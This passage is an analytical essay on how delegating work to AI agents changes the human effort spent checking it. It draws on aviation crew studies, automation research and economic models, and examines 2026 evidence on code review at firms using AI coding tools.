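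Other evidence suggested that a third crew member might help. In a voluntary incident reporting system, two-person crews probably reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews did. Among the near-collisions that three-person crews reported and had spotted in time to take evasive action, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. The task force gave these reports little weight because no one had verified them and most did not record the size of the crew. It also cited a study of approach and landing accidents in which the third person had alerted the pilot to a deviation in only two of 12 cases.

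Besides accident statistics, the FAA had relied on more than 1,000 hours of flight tests before it approved the DC-9-80, the version at the centre of the dispute. Some tests imitated airline schedules, with bad weather, equipment failures and a pilot who pretended to be incapacitated. The main pilots' union objected that the tests neglected mental workload. The task force accepted that the usual method, which lists the crew's tasks and the time each one takes, does not measure mental workload or stress, but it found no generally accepted method that did. It considered the opinions of experienced pilots perhaps the best evidence available. However, those opinions depended on what the pilots were used to. Those used to flying in crews of three tended to doubt that crews of two were as safe, while those used to crews of two tended to disagree.

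Reducing the cockpit crew from three people to two cut crew hours per flight by a third. Automation and simpler systems removed some of the flight engineer's tasks, and the pilots took over others. There may be little left to cut. Flight Safety Foundation describes tests in which two-pilot crews used checklists more accurately and kept to the flight path better than pilots who worked alone or whose colleague was away from the controls for part of the flight.

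### What made less checking acceptable

Factories and airlines both relied on processes that behaved predictably. A machine under Shewhart's statistical control makes the same part at the same fault rate, and an airline flies one certified type of aircraft by standard procedures. An agent's pull requests vary much more, so it is uncertain whether sampling can work for them.

People could also agree on what counted as a failure, such as a part failing its test or an aircraft having an accident that investigators recorded. They could then estimate an error rate and decide how much checking it justified. The evidence was much stronger in the factory, where Dodge and Romig could work with a fault rate of 0.45%, than in aviation, where the task force had to compare a few dozen accidents over a decade.

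Someone with authority then approved the reduction. The buyer of telephone parts chose the tolerance of 3% and the 10% risk of accepting a worse batch. The FAA set the minimum crew for each type of aircraft. An inspector who ignored 830 parts out of 1,000 under an approved sampling plan was doing the job properly, but would have been neglecting it if they had made that decision alone. The plan also specified when to go back to full inspection. Aircraft designers added backup systems in case the automation failed.

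Legal review lacked much of this, because each lawsuit brings new documents and a new request, so a fault rate from the last case may not apply to the next. And when seven trained teams disagree about whether a quarter or a half of the documents are responsive, no one has a reliable answer to compare the software with. Radiologists can measure some of their errors, because a missed tumour often shows up later. But a radiologist who skipped half the slices to save time would have no approved plan to cite if the tumour was in the slices they skipped.

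### The work that remained

Reducing the number of people or inspections does not necessarily make the remaining work easier. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants, power stations and other automated processes. She argued that a designer who tries to eliminate an unreliable human operator still leaves that person the tasks the designer could not automate, which in practice are monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

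Operators lose the skills they need for taking over because they seldom use them. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with a few actions, but after months of monitoring, the same person may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people taught only in a classroom may never learn it properly. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once controlled processes by hand, and that their successors would never have had that practice.

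Operators also need to know the current state of the process. People who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such time and must act on very little information. The system has probably failed because something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than usual when the workload is highest.

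Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the person cannot check each decision as it happens. At best, operators can judge whether the overall result seems acceptable.

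Some people respond to automation by doing the work twice. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer to help them, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process back to manual.

Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier experiments and observations, and it does not measure how many hours operators worked. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies she described remained.

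Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews for NASA, found similar problems in automated cockpits. People usually credit him with finding that automation cut pilots' workload when it was already low and added to it when it was high. During a long cruise, the autopilot leaves the crew with little to do. Near an airport, a controller may assign a different runway, and the pilots then have to reprogram the flight computer while they descend, talk on the radio and look out for other aircraft.

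Wiener's own summaries are more cautious. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, followed Boeing 757 crews at two airlines for three years. The crews were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had "mixed feelings" about how automation affected their workload. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener concludes that workload may go up or down, that pilots have less time to look outside near airports, and that they do less physical work but more planning and monitoring. Workload can therefore fall on average but be higher at its peaks, and a crew needs enough people for the peaks.

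Too little work can also be a problem. FlightGlobal quotes a 1994 comment, made after more than a decade of automated cockpits, that pilots had to act to stay aware of what was happening and that their workload might need to increase.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift or, where that was impractical, giving them regular practice on a simulator. Both take time that a simple count of oversight hours would leave out. She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might require the most training because their operators get little practice on the job.

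## Why might cheaper work leave more to check?

Laundry and medical images both multiplied as machines improved. The share of the time saving that such growth uses up depends on how strongly demand responds to cost. Economists have a simple way to calculate this, and it applies to checking work as well as doing it.

### A task that falls from nine hours to two

Suppose a task takes one person 8 hours to do and a colleague 1 hour to check. With an agent, someone spends half an hour writing the instructions and 1.5 hours checking the result, so the human time per task falls from 9 hours to 2.

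Checking will probably take longer when agents do the work, though not for every task. A reviewer could assume that a colleague who had spent a day on something understood it, but can't assume the same of an agent. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, includes a similar mechanism. When research is hard to produce, the difficulty screens out some weak work, and easier production helps weaker researchers imitate stronger ones. The paper also cites a survey of scientists who said AI saved them time, 46% of whom spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

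The elasticity of demand, e, measures how many more tasks people order when tasks get cheaper. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% fall in cost leads to about 0.5% more tasks. If e stays constant, the number of tasks grows by the ratio of the old cost to the new one, raised to the power e:

N = (9 / 2)^e = 4.5^e

For every task that people used to order, the results are as follows:

| Elasticity of demand | Tasks | Hours of checking | All human hours |
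|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 14.3 | 19.1 |

Total human hours fall whenever e is below 1. When e is 0.5, they fall by more than half, yet the hours spent checking more than triple. Checking hours rise even when demand doesn't respond at all, because each check takes longer. If a check still took 1 hour, any growth in the number of tasks would increase checking hours.

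At an elasticity of 1.5, people do more work in total than before they had agents. This resembles the Jevons paradox, which Alex Imas and a co-author illustrate with the steam engine in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* When engines began to use coal more efficiently, coal consumption soared because many new uses became worth paying for.

If better tools cut the check to 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, a finished task takes 0.7 hours instead of 9, a ratio of about 12.9. At an elasticity of 0.5, people order 3.6 times as many tasks and spend about 0.7 hours checking them, less than the original hour. Oversight and total labour both shrink. At an elasticity of 1, though, people order 12.9 times as many tasks, which need 2.6 hours of checking. Checking time stays at the original hour when the elasticity is about 0.63.

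Faster checking also makes each task cheaper, so people order more tasks, which offsets part of the time saved. To keep total checking time at one hour, the time per check would have to fall from 60 minutes to about 18 if the elasticity is 0.5, and to less than 4 if it is 1. Still, at every elasticity in the table, 12-minute checks take fewer total hours than 90-minute checks.

The example ignores the price of running the agents, and it assumes that whoever orders the work takes the checking time into account. It also assumes that someone is available to do all the checking. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models what happens in the short run, when the number of qualified people is fixed:

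checked share = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity / human checking needed)

Here m is the share of the checking that machines can do at any volume. If m is 0.2 and people have time for half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. In the worked example, suppose machines do none of the checking, the elasticity is 0.5 and reviewers still have one hour. Checking every task would take 3.2 hours, so they check about 31% of them. The formula doesn't measure how many faults the other 69% contain, which depends on how good the agents are.

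### When only one step speeds up

Extra production may also be worth little without extra checking. If nobody can use a bug fix until someone has reviewed it, writing and reviewing are complements, so speeding up the writing makes an hour of reviewing more valuable.

The best-known version of this argument is the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product's quality depends on the quality of each step multiplied together. If one step out of ten succeeds only half the time, perfect work on the other nine cannot raise the product's chance of success above 50%. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the labour economist David Autor, who applied this idea to automation in 2015, arguing that when machines make some steps cheaper, faster or more reliable, the remaining human steps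 become more valuable.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to whole economies. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". For just two tasks, production P and verification V, their formula becomes

Y = (P^((σ−1)/σ) + V^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. They use a value of 0.3. If P and V start out equal and production doubles while verification stays the same, output rises by about 25%. If production grows tenfold, output rises by 34%, and no amount of further production can push the gain above 35%. In a competitive market, verification's share of the income would meanwhile go from 50% to more than 99%.

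These figures depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti take their value from research on how readily machines substitute for labour, where recent estimates go as high as 0.7. At 0.7, the same tenfold increase in production would multiply output by 2.4. They do not estimate σ for production and checking. It could be lower than 0.3 for a bridge design and far higher for a holiday itinerary.

There is evidence that weak links matter for computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income paid to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. That fits an elasticity of substitution below one, where an input's share of income falls as it becomes more abundant. The lost share went to everything that computers can't do, and checking is only part of that. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that computers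 invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. That decision is part of delegating a task rather than overseeing it.

Checking can also take up a larger share of human time without taking more hours. In the worked example, checking rose from 11% of the human time per task before agents to 75% afterwards. If each check took 12 minutes, the share would be 29%, still well above 11%, but at an elasticity of 0.5 the total hours of checking would fall.

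In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) describe a more hopeful effect of complementarity. In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can concentrate on the others and do them better, which they call the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose a worker spends four hours producing something and four hours checking it, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, as in the walk-through of Imas and a co-author's model. If a machine takes over production, the worker can check for all eight hours, which doubles the quality of the checking. The final result is then better as long as the machine's production is more than half as good as the worker's. In reality, the second four hours would probably catch fewer faults than the first four.

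The benefit also disappears if the volume grows. If the machine delivers ten items instead of one, the worker has 48 minutes to check each, a fifth of the original checking time. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans treats how demand responds to cheaper work as an open question that must be answered for each occupation. A lawyer freed from routine documents may give each client more careful advice, take on more clients, or find that the firm needs fewer lawyers.

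### When people stop checking

People can accept an agent's output without reading it, and most of the time this may do no harm. The weak-link argument leaves out this possibility because it assumes that unchecked work is worthless. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out when a rational worker would accept output without reading it.

The worker in their model can do the task by hand, delegate it and accept whatever comes back, or delegate it and check the result. More effort catches more faults, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer than the last. If the worker finds a fault, the worker redoes the task by hand. For a check that catches every fault, the expected gain is

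(1 − p) × (value of catching a fault) − (cost of the check)

where p is the chance that the AI gets the task right.

In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker gains 8 units from a success, loses 6 from a failure, and succeeds 75% of the time when working by hand. If redoing the task uses up 2.5 units, catching a fault is worth (8 + 6) × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 units. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, a full check is worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 units on average, so the worker should do it if it uses up 1 unit. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same check is worth only 0.4 units, and the worker should skip it.

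The employer may still want the check. In the same settings, the employer gains 14 units from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30% of the worker's costs. Catching a fault is therefore worth 18.75 units to the employer, so even with the better AI, the check is worth 0.05 × 18.75 ≈ 0.94 units to the employer and costs it 0.3. The worker rationally skips a check that the employer would want, without being lazy or overestimating the AI. A worker who does overestimate the AI will delegate even more.

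Huang and colleagues show that workers can switch to delegation suddenly. In their basic model, delegating only part of a task is never best, so a slight improvement in the AI or a slight difference in a worker's skill can move the worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. The change is gradual if delegation becomes more burdensome as a worker does more of it. Their model also implies that a better AI can lead to worse results if it prompts people who are poor at spotting its mistakes to stop doing the work themselves.

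The paper illustrates its model with records of a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without an AI system. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it matched experts' labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14. The AI's help cut the average time per case by about a third. By the model's estimate, checking took up 91% of the remaining time but caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. A difference of two cases is far too small to show that the AI made the clinician worse, and the 9% figure depends on the model's assumptions. But the example illustrates how someone can save time overall and still spend nearly all the remaining time on checks that catch few errors.

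*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experimental evidence that fits the model's basic idea: how often people accepted wrong AI output depended on how hard it was to check. But the model covers one task at a time, so it doesn't predict the total workload. It explains why people might check fewer tasks, and check them faster, as agents improve, but not how many tasks there will be.

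Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, look at the same choice across an entire economy. They give every task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating each task but does not change the cost of verifying it. They therefore expect agents to take on new kinds of work faster than people can afford to check it. They define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to verify.

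This gap is an imperfect measure of the danger because it subtracts one total from another. Suppose agents can cheaply do half of all tasks and people can afford to verify half, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet 20% of tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone". They argue that competition will push firms to use agents there anyway, since each firm keeps the profits while others bear much of the damage. They therefore mainly forecast more unchecked work, and reviewers' hours might not rise at all.

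Their cost to verify is also a poor measure of those hours, because the formula multiplies the expert's wage by the time until the outcome is known, on the reasoning that the expert remains liable until then. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up paid off. A decision that takes ten minutes to review can therefore have a very high cost to verify.

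Some of the conclusion follows from definitions. The paper's production function combines human judgment and steering with measurable work, which people or verified agents can do. Once a check becomes measurable, for example because software can run it as a test, it counts as measurable work. By definition, human verification covers only what nobody has yet automated, so progress in automated checking can never make it look easier.

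The bottleneck in that function is also milder than the one in Jones and Tonetti's model. Catalini and colleagues use a Cobb-Douglas form, which sets the elasticity of substitution at one. If the two kinds of work have equal weight, a tenfold increase in measurable work multiplies effective labour by about 3.2 even when human judgment doesn't grow, and effective labour has no ceiling. Their strict limit on useful output comes from a separate assumption, that unverified agent work contributes nothing and wastes resources. That assumption seems too strong for many everyday tasks, where an unchecked result is usually fine.

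Their most plausible long-run worry is that too few people will be able to check the work. Experts check faster with experience, but they gain that experience by doing routine work, which firms automate first. Bainbridge had the same concern about plant operators in 1983. If fewer juniors learn the trade, the number of qualified checkers could shrink as the volume of agents' work grows. Experts' wages may also rise faster than their speed, which would make each check more expensive even though it takes less time.

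### Checking only the end of the chain

A person who delegates several steps at once may need to check only the last one. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If an AI system does the three middle steps in one go, the data scientist reviews the report without looking at the intermediate results. Checking then takes the same effort however many steps the chain contains.

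The expected human time for a chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time needed to prompt the AI and check the final output once, and each q is the chance that the AI completes a particular step correctly. If any step fails, the person has to try the whole chain again.

Suppose a task has three steps, the AI succeeds at each 90% of the time, and an attempt takes 30 minutes of human time, whether it covers one step or all three. Prompting and checking each step separately takes 3 × 30 / 0.9 = 100 minutes on average. Having the AI chain all three steps and checking only the final result takes 30 / 0.9³ ≈ 41 minutes. With a success rate of 50% per step, the separate steps take 180 minutes and the chain takes 240. For three equally hard steps, chaining saves time when the AI succeeds at each more than about 58% of the time.

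Chains can also include steps that people do better than the AI. Even if the data scientist is slightly better at finding data, letting the AI do it may still be more efficient, because handing the step back to a person would add another point where someone has to stop to read and approve the AI's work. As agents become more reliable, chains get longer, leaving fewer checkpoints.

Of the models discussed here, this is the most favourable to a shrinking workload. In the three-step example, human time falls unless people order more than 2.4 times as many reports. That time includes prompting as well as oversight, but the saving applies to both.

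The model's weak point is the assumption that the final output reveals every failure. If the AI fetches last year's sales figures by mistake, the analysis may still be correct and the report well written, and only someone who goes back to the data will notice. At a 90% success rate per step, 27% of attempts contain at least one failure. Under the model's assumptions, the data scientist recognises all of these from the report alone, in the same 30 minutes it would take to check a single step. In practice, as the chain gets longer, either checking takes longer or more failures go unnoticed.

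The model also assumes that steps fail independently and that each new attempt is independent of earlier ones. But an agent that has misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again. The data scientist would then have to work out what went wrong, which takes more time than asking again.

Demirer and colleagues tested some of the model's predictions by matching lists of the tasks in American occupations with records of how people use Anthropic's AI models. They used a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order. As predicted, the steps people hand to AI tend to be adjacent, and people hand over less in occupations where the suitable steps are scattered. This supports the idea that chains matter for what people delegate, but the data don't show how long anyone spent checking.

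### Saturated demand and easy checks

The rebound in the worked example depends on people continuing to want more, and often they reach a point where they don't. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) studied two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. At first, demand rose so much as prices fell that employment grew along with productivity. Later, once people had most of the cloth and cars they wanted, further price cuts brought few new sales, and jobs disappeared.

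If demand for agents' work follows this pattern, the elasticity will start high and fall towards zero. Suppose people in the worked example never want more than twice as many tasks as before, however little time each takes to check. At that limit, oversight takes 3 hours with 90-minute checks and 24 minutes with 12-minute checks, and any faster checking reduces the total further. But Bessen found that manufacturing jobs kept growing for a century or more before demand became saturated. A company may also run out of bugs worth fixing and then use its agents to add features.

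Another objection is that some results are far easier to check than to produce. Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, while checking a completed grid takes a minute or two. For work like this, the time needed for each check could fall enough to outweigh even a large increase in volume. Catalini and colleagues accept that such tasks exist, and note that the first widely used AI systems produced chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. Early experience with AI may therefore make oversight look easier than it will be for longer tasks.

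Software can do some checks with almost no human effort. In the formula from *Execution and Evaluation*, if machines can do 80% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the checked share rises from 60% to 90%. But a test only detects what someone thought to test for, so a test for crashes will pass the bug fix that silently fills in today's date.

Someone also has to do the easy checks. Anyone can look up in a minute whether a cited paper exists, but *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in which at least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. A reviewer with several papers, each citing dozens of others, would need hours to check every reference, and few are likely to spend that long when most of the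 references are real.

More checking would at least give firms a strong reason to automate it. Imas and a co-author argue that a firm gains much more from automating the last human task in a job than from automating one task out of twenty, because it can save the whole wage only when no human tasks remain. If agents reduce a job to checking, checking becomes that last task.

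## What has happened to code reviewers?

Programmers were among the first to hand large amounts of work to AI agents, and their tools record every change and review. Three large studies from 2026 use these records, and all show that developers with AI tools produce far more code. Finished software increased much less in the two studies that also measured it. The two that looked closely at reviewers, one at a single company and the other at hundreds of firms, differ on whether reviewers responded by checking more or less.

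*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said developers were opening at least 25% more pull requests than before they had AI tools. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey, so work records are better evidence than these opinions.

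### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by pull requests merged per engineer each month. The company, which sells an online customer-support platform to other businesses, did not limit spending on AI coding tools. The technology chief and colleagues studied the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026. They consider it close to a best case for AI and treat its results as an upper bound.

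The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them AI-authored. The tools probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted AI with coworkers in the same months and attributed a rise of about 46% to the tools, and two stricter methods gave smaller estimates. But reviewers had to deal with all the extra pull requests, whatever their cause.

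The pull requests also got longer, with the median growing from 35 changed lines to 61. Because the company had more developers, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The number of active authors must also have grown about 1.5-fold, since pull requests per author grew 2.09-fold (3.1 / 2.09 ≈ 1.5). The ratio of reviewers to authors therefore stayed about the same, and reviewers had more to review because each author submitted twice as many pull requests.

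The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning one in which a human reviewer wrote a comment, fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests that developers used to open, these shares give roughly the following numbers:

| Kind of human review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
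| Written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

Human review therefore grew in total while covering a smaller share of the work. People reviewed about 211 pull requests for every 89 they had reviewed before, or 2.4 times as many. The average reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many as before. That is less than the doubling reported by He and colleagues, because their measure of load also counts pull requests that no person reviewed.

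Nearly all the growth in each reviewer's work came from approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of close attention to give, but three pull requests a month is few enough that the limit may not have been time. Some reviewers may comment only when they find a problem, and some may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment.

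The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, while the share of all pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. By the end, 32% had no human review and only 16% had no automated one, so an AI system must have reviewed at least half of the pull requests that no person did.

### Longer queues, slightly longer days

Pull requests written with AI also took longer to get through human review. He and colleagues compared them with other pull requests of the same size by the same author in the same month. Those with the AI label took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merge or closure. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The company decides which pull requests get the label, and the labeled ones may differ from the others in ways besides size, such as complexity.

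In 2025, the time within which the company finished 90% of its merged pull requests, counted from the first commit, rose to about 66 hours. It fell in early 2026 because the company sent a smaller share of its pull requests through substantive human review and, late in the period, began to approve some automatically. For pull requests that did get a substantive human review, the same figure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

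Developers' working days changed less than their review queues. Developers had recorded activity on an average of 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The time between a developer's first and last recorded action of the day rose from 4.7 hours to 5.6. These figures probably overstate the extra work, because every added pull request leaves its own timestamp. They also cover all of a developer's activity and don't separate out the time spent reviewing. Still, they suggest that the company met most of the extra demand for review by checking code less thoroughly, and only a little of it through longer hours.

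### What reverts miss

If reviewers had begun to let bad code through, we would expect more reverts (changes that undo an earlier change). The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise for developers who adopted AI. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, since many obviously broken changes would have been hard to hide.

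Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, and a less obvious one, such as a bug fix that silently fills in today's date on a form, may go unnoticed for months. Developers also often repair a faulty change with a new one instead of undoing it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The records do not show whether the additional fixes dealt with old faults or new ones introduced by AI tools.

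He and colleagues tried to find out by looking at what authors did next. Authors opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often within a week of merging a pull request with the AI label than after merging one without it. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. This test misses any fault that a colleague repaired or that took more than two weeks to surface.

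Growth in the number of changes can also make the revert rate look lower than it is. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes, always a month after the merge, and the number of changes doubles from 1,000 in one month to 2,000 in the next. In the second month they revert 20 of the first month's changes, so only about 1% of that month's pull requests are reverts. At the company, the number of reverts per developer did rise, by about 1.4 times.

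The revert rate also doesn't measure how easy the code will be to change later, or how many people understand it. Reviewers learn a program partly by reading other people's changes to it. If nobody reads a change, there may be nobody who knows that part of the program well enough to review the next one.

### Review at 655 firms

One company with a public target and an unlimited budget may be unusual. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied hundreds of firms that use Jellyfish, a service that analyses engineering teams' activity. They combined code records from GitHub with calendars and data from Jira, a program for listing and tracking tasks.

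Chen and Stratton again use a staggered difference-in-differences design, but this time they compare firms instead of individual developers. They argue that the timing of each firm's adoption of coding agents was partly accidental, because security checks, legal approval and small trials take much longer at some firms. Their estimates tend to be lower than those from studies of individual users because they average over everyone at a firm that has adopted agents, including engineers who never use them.

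The results changed between versions. The version of 4 August 2026 covers 718 firms up to March 2026. A revision of 14 November covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the revision's main figures.

| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
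| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |

A finished task here is a Jira issue that the team has marked as resolved, which happens once the work is in use. The November estimate for finished tasks is slightly higher than the maximum in the August version. This may be because the five extra months of data include better agents, or firms that had learned to use them, but the set of firms also changed. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code did. Bigger tasks would have hidden some of the growth, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. In the August version, they found no change in the average predicted time.

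Much of the additional code was waiting for review. According to Woodruff, the November revision reports that the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and reviews lasted 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6%. The August version also reports that a larger share of code updates needed revisions. These findings suggest that review became slower and stricter.

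Firms also moved labour from writing code to reviewing it. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. If the combined time did not change, review's share of it rose from about a third to about half. The August version found no significant effect on the number of engineers, although it could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

The labour estimate also helps separate working time from waiting time. Review labour rose by 43.4% and the number of pull requests by 35.7%, so labour per pull request rose by only about 6% (1.434 / 1.357 ≈ 1.06). In the equation for the oversight workload, N grew by more than a third and f × t hardly changed. Review labour per line of code did not rise. Yet each review lasted more than 50% longer, so most of the added time must have been waiting, for instance for an author to respond or a reviewer to return to the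 change. This calculation combines separate estimates, each with a margin of error, but it suggests that reviewers were keeping up with the volume of code and not reading each line more slowly.

Woodruff, a software developer, withdrew his claim that most teams respond to the increase in pull requests by approving them without proper review. He had made the claim only days before reading the revision. He now thinks review is working, though under a heavy load. Far more pull requests arrive, but only slightly more software reaches customers, and the number of bug reports per developer has not changed significantly. He attributes the gap between pull requests and released software to bad code that reviewers caught and sent back.

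That is plausible, but some of the difference may have other causes. Developers may open several pull requests for a task that used to need one, or write code that was never worth finishing. Bug reports are also an incomplete measure of harm, since one report can describe a spelling mistake or a day-long outage. One engineer among the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages that AI-generated code had caused. The engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve such code.

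A firm cannot easily clear its review queue by hiring. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. If firms had picked reviewers at random, the figure would have been 17.2%. New employees and engineers moved from other teams add little review capacity until they have learned part of the program.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gain from AI tools through the stages of software production. They used public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers and Microsoft's data on who used which tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. A comparison developer from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would have made the tools look less effective than they were.

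They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work on their own until a task is finished. For developers who adopted all three, activity at each stage rose as follows:

| Stage | Activity compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
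| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

They explain this pattern with a weak-link model like the one Jones and Tonetti apply to whole economies. At each stage, human effort turns the output of the previous stage into something larger, for example by combining commits into a pull request or reviewing a pull request so it can go into a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the previous stage's output and human effort.

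An elasticity of 0.25 means that when code becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, producers use only about 0.25% more code per hour of human effort. Suppose code and human effort each account for half the cost, and code then becomes ten times cheaper relative to human effort. Producers would use 10^0.25 ≈ 1.8 times as much code per human hour, and human effort would account for about 85% of the cost. With an elasticity of one, they would use ten times as much code per human hour, and the cost would still be split evenly.

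The same number limits how much the additional code is worth. In the two-input formula from Jones and Tonetti's model, with equal starting amounts and fixed human effort, even an unlimited supply of code raises output by only about 26%. The increase is 35% if the number is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use. To get more out of the agents, a firm would have to increase human effort or find a way to need less of it.

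Demirer and colleagues inferred the 0.25 figure from how the gains fade, not from time spent reviewing. Human effort in their model includes everything people do between the first line of code and the release, so the figure is not a measurement of code review. The largest drop in the gains also comes before review begins. Lines of code rose by a factor of 17.3 and pull requests by a factor of 2.5, a sevenfold difference, while the difference between pull requests and releases is about twofold. AI tools may write longer code for the same job. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because a team that releases monthly may put more into each version without releasing more often.

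Customers may be another bottleneck. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor, or people have not had time to discover them. If few people want more software, developers will eventually have less reason to produce it, and reviewers will have less to check.

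### Why review slowed at many firms and thinned at one

Both studies of reviewers found longer delays, but they differed on how closely changes were scrutinised. In Chen and Stratton's data, reviewers did more work and wrote more comments per change, whereas at the company with the mandate, a growing share of pull requests went through with no written comment or no human reviewer.

The size of the increase probably explains much of this. At the average firm in the November revision, pull requests rose by about 36%, and firms met the increase with 43% more review labour. At the single company, volume tripled. Its reviewers would have needed more than three times the hours to review each pull request as carefully as before, because the pull requests were also longer. A manager can find 43% more time for review by taking it from coding, but is unlikely to find 200% more that way.

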